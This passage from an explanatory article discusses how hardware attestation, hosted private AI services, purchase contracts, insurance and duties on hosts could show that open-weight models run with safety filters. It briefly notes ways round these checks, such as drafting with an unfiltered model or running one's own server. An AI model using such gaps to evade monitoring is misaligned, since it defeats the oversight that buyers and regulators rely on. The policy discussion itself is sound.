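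The engineering may be feasible. One reader replied to the proposal that iPhones block software Apple hasn't approved, and that nobody has published a way around this on a recent iPhone with up-to-date software. The reader would prefer a check built into Nvidia's chips, but expects Nvidia's attestation technology to have more undiscovered flaws because fewer people have tested it.

Apple, however, gains from controlling what its phones run, while Nvidia sells more chips if the chips can run anything. The proposal's author built a prototype on AMD's SEV-SNP but considers incentives and industry agreement bigger obstacles than the technology. Customers could also raise Schoen's objection about control, since someone who bought a graphics card for games or research would need an outside authority's permission for some lawful uses.

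### Proof from people who want to give it

The copying argument rules out claims about every copy of a model, but many useful claims concern only one copy. For example, a client who sends confidential papers to a company that hosts an open model has little reason to care about an unfiltered copy elsewhere that never receives them.

Companies already sell this kind of proof. Gloria Z cites private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil. The reader who mentioned iPhones had just used Tinfoil for a private conversation with the open model Kimi K3. Gloria Z hopes regulators could build on these products instead of persuading companies to install something new, but warns that a company gains little from making its product withstand a government, so it may neglect tedious work such as checking for revoked keys.

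Sokhansanj proposes something similar for individuals: an "ethical runtime environment", which would be an optional layer around a local model with limits that users set for themselves. A therapist could block answers that might harm a vulnerable patient, and a researcher could turn on an audit log. Users could switch the layer off, so it wouldn't restrain anyone who wanted to cause harm. But if trusted hardware attested that the layer was running, the therapist could show this to a patient or a professional body.

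Buyers can make attestation, which is otherwise voluntary, a condition of sale. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself is responsible for access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. A city government that hires such an organisation could require an attestation report with every answer and refuse to pay for answers without one. The contractor could still draft an answer with an unfiltered model and pass it through the approved one, but the city would at least know that the filter had checked the final text.

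Insurance could work in a similar way. An insurer can't prove that the law firm has no second copy, but it could write a policy that covers only work with a valid record from the approved system. To claim for a mistake, the firm would have to produce that record. Work done on the laptop would be uninsured, which would give the firm's partners a reason to discourage its use. The insurer would still need to guard against forged records and check how much the filter misses.

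Legal duties would probably be most useful if they fell on businesses that serve open models to others. AISI says that a host can apply monitoring, filters and user bans to its own customers, although nobody can apply them to every copy of a model once its weights are public. Sokhansanj notes that data centres require investment and a physical presence, which makes oversight easier. Many people who want to use the largest open models will have to rent computing power because these models don't fit on a laptop.

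A host could probably afford the filter. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a host running DeepSeek could add some checking and still charge far less than the Opus price. The duty would be harder to enforce against hosts abroad, and it wouldn't cover a criminal group that bought its own server.
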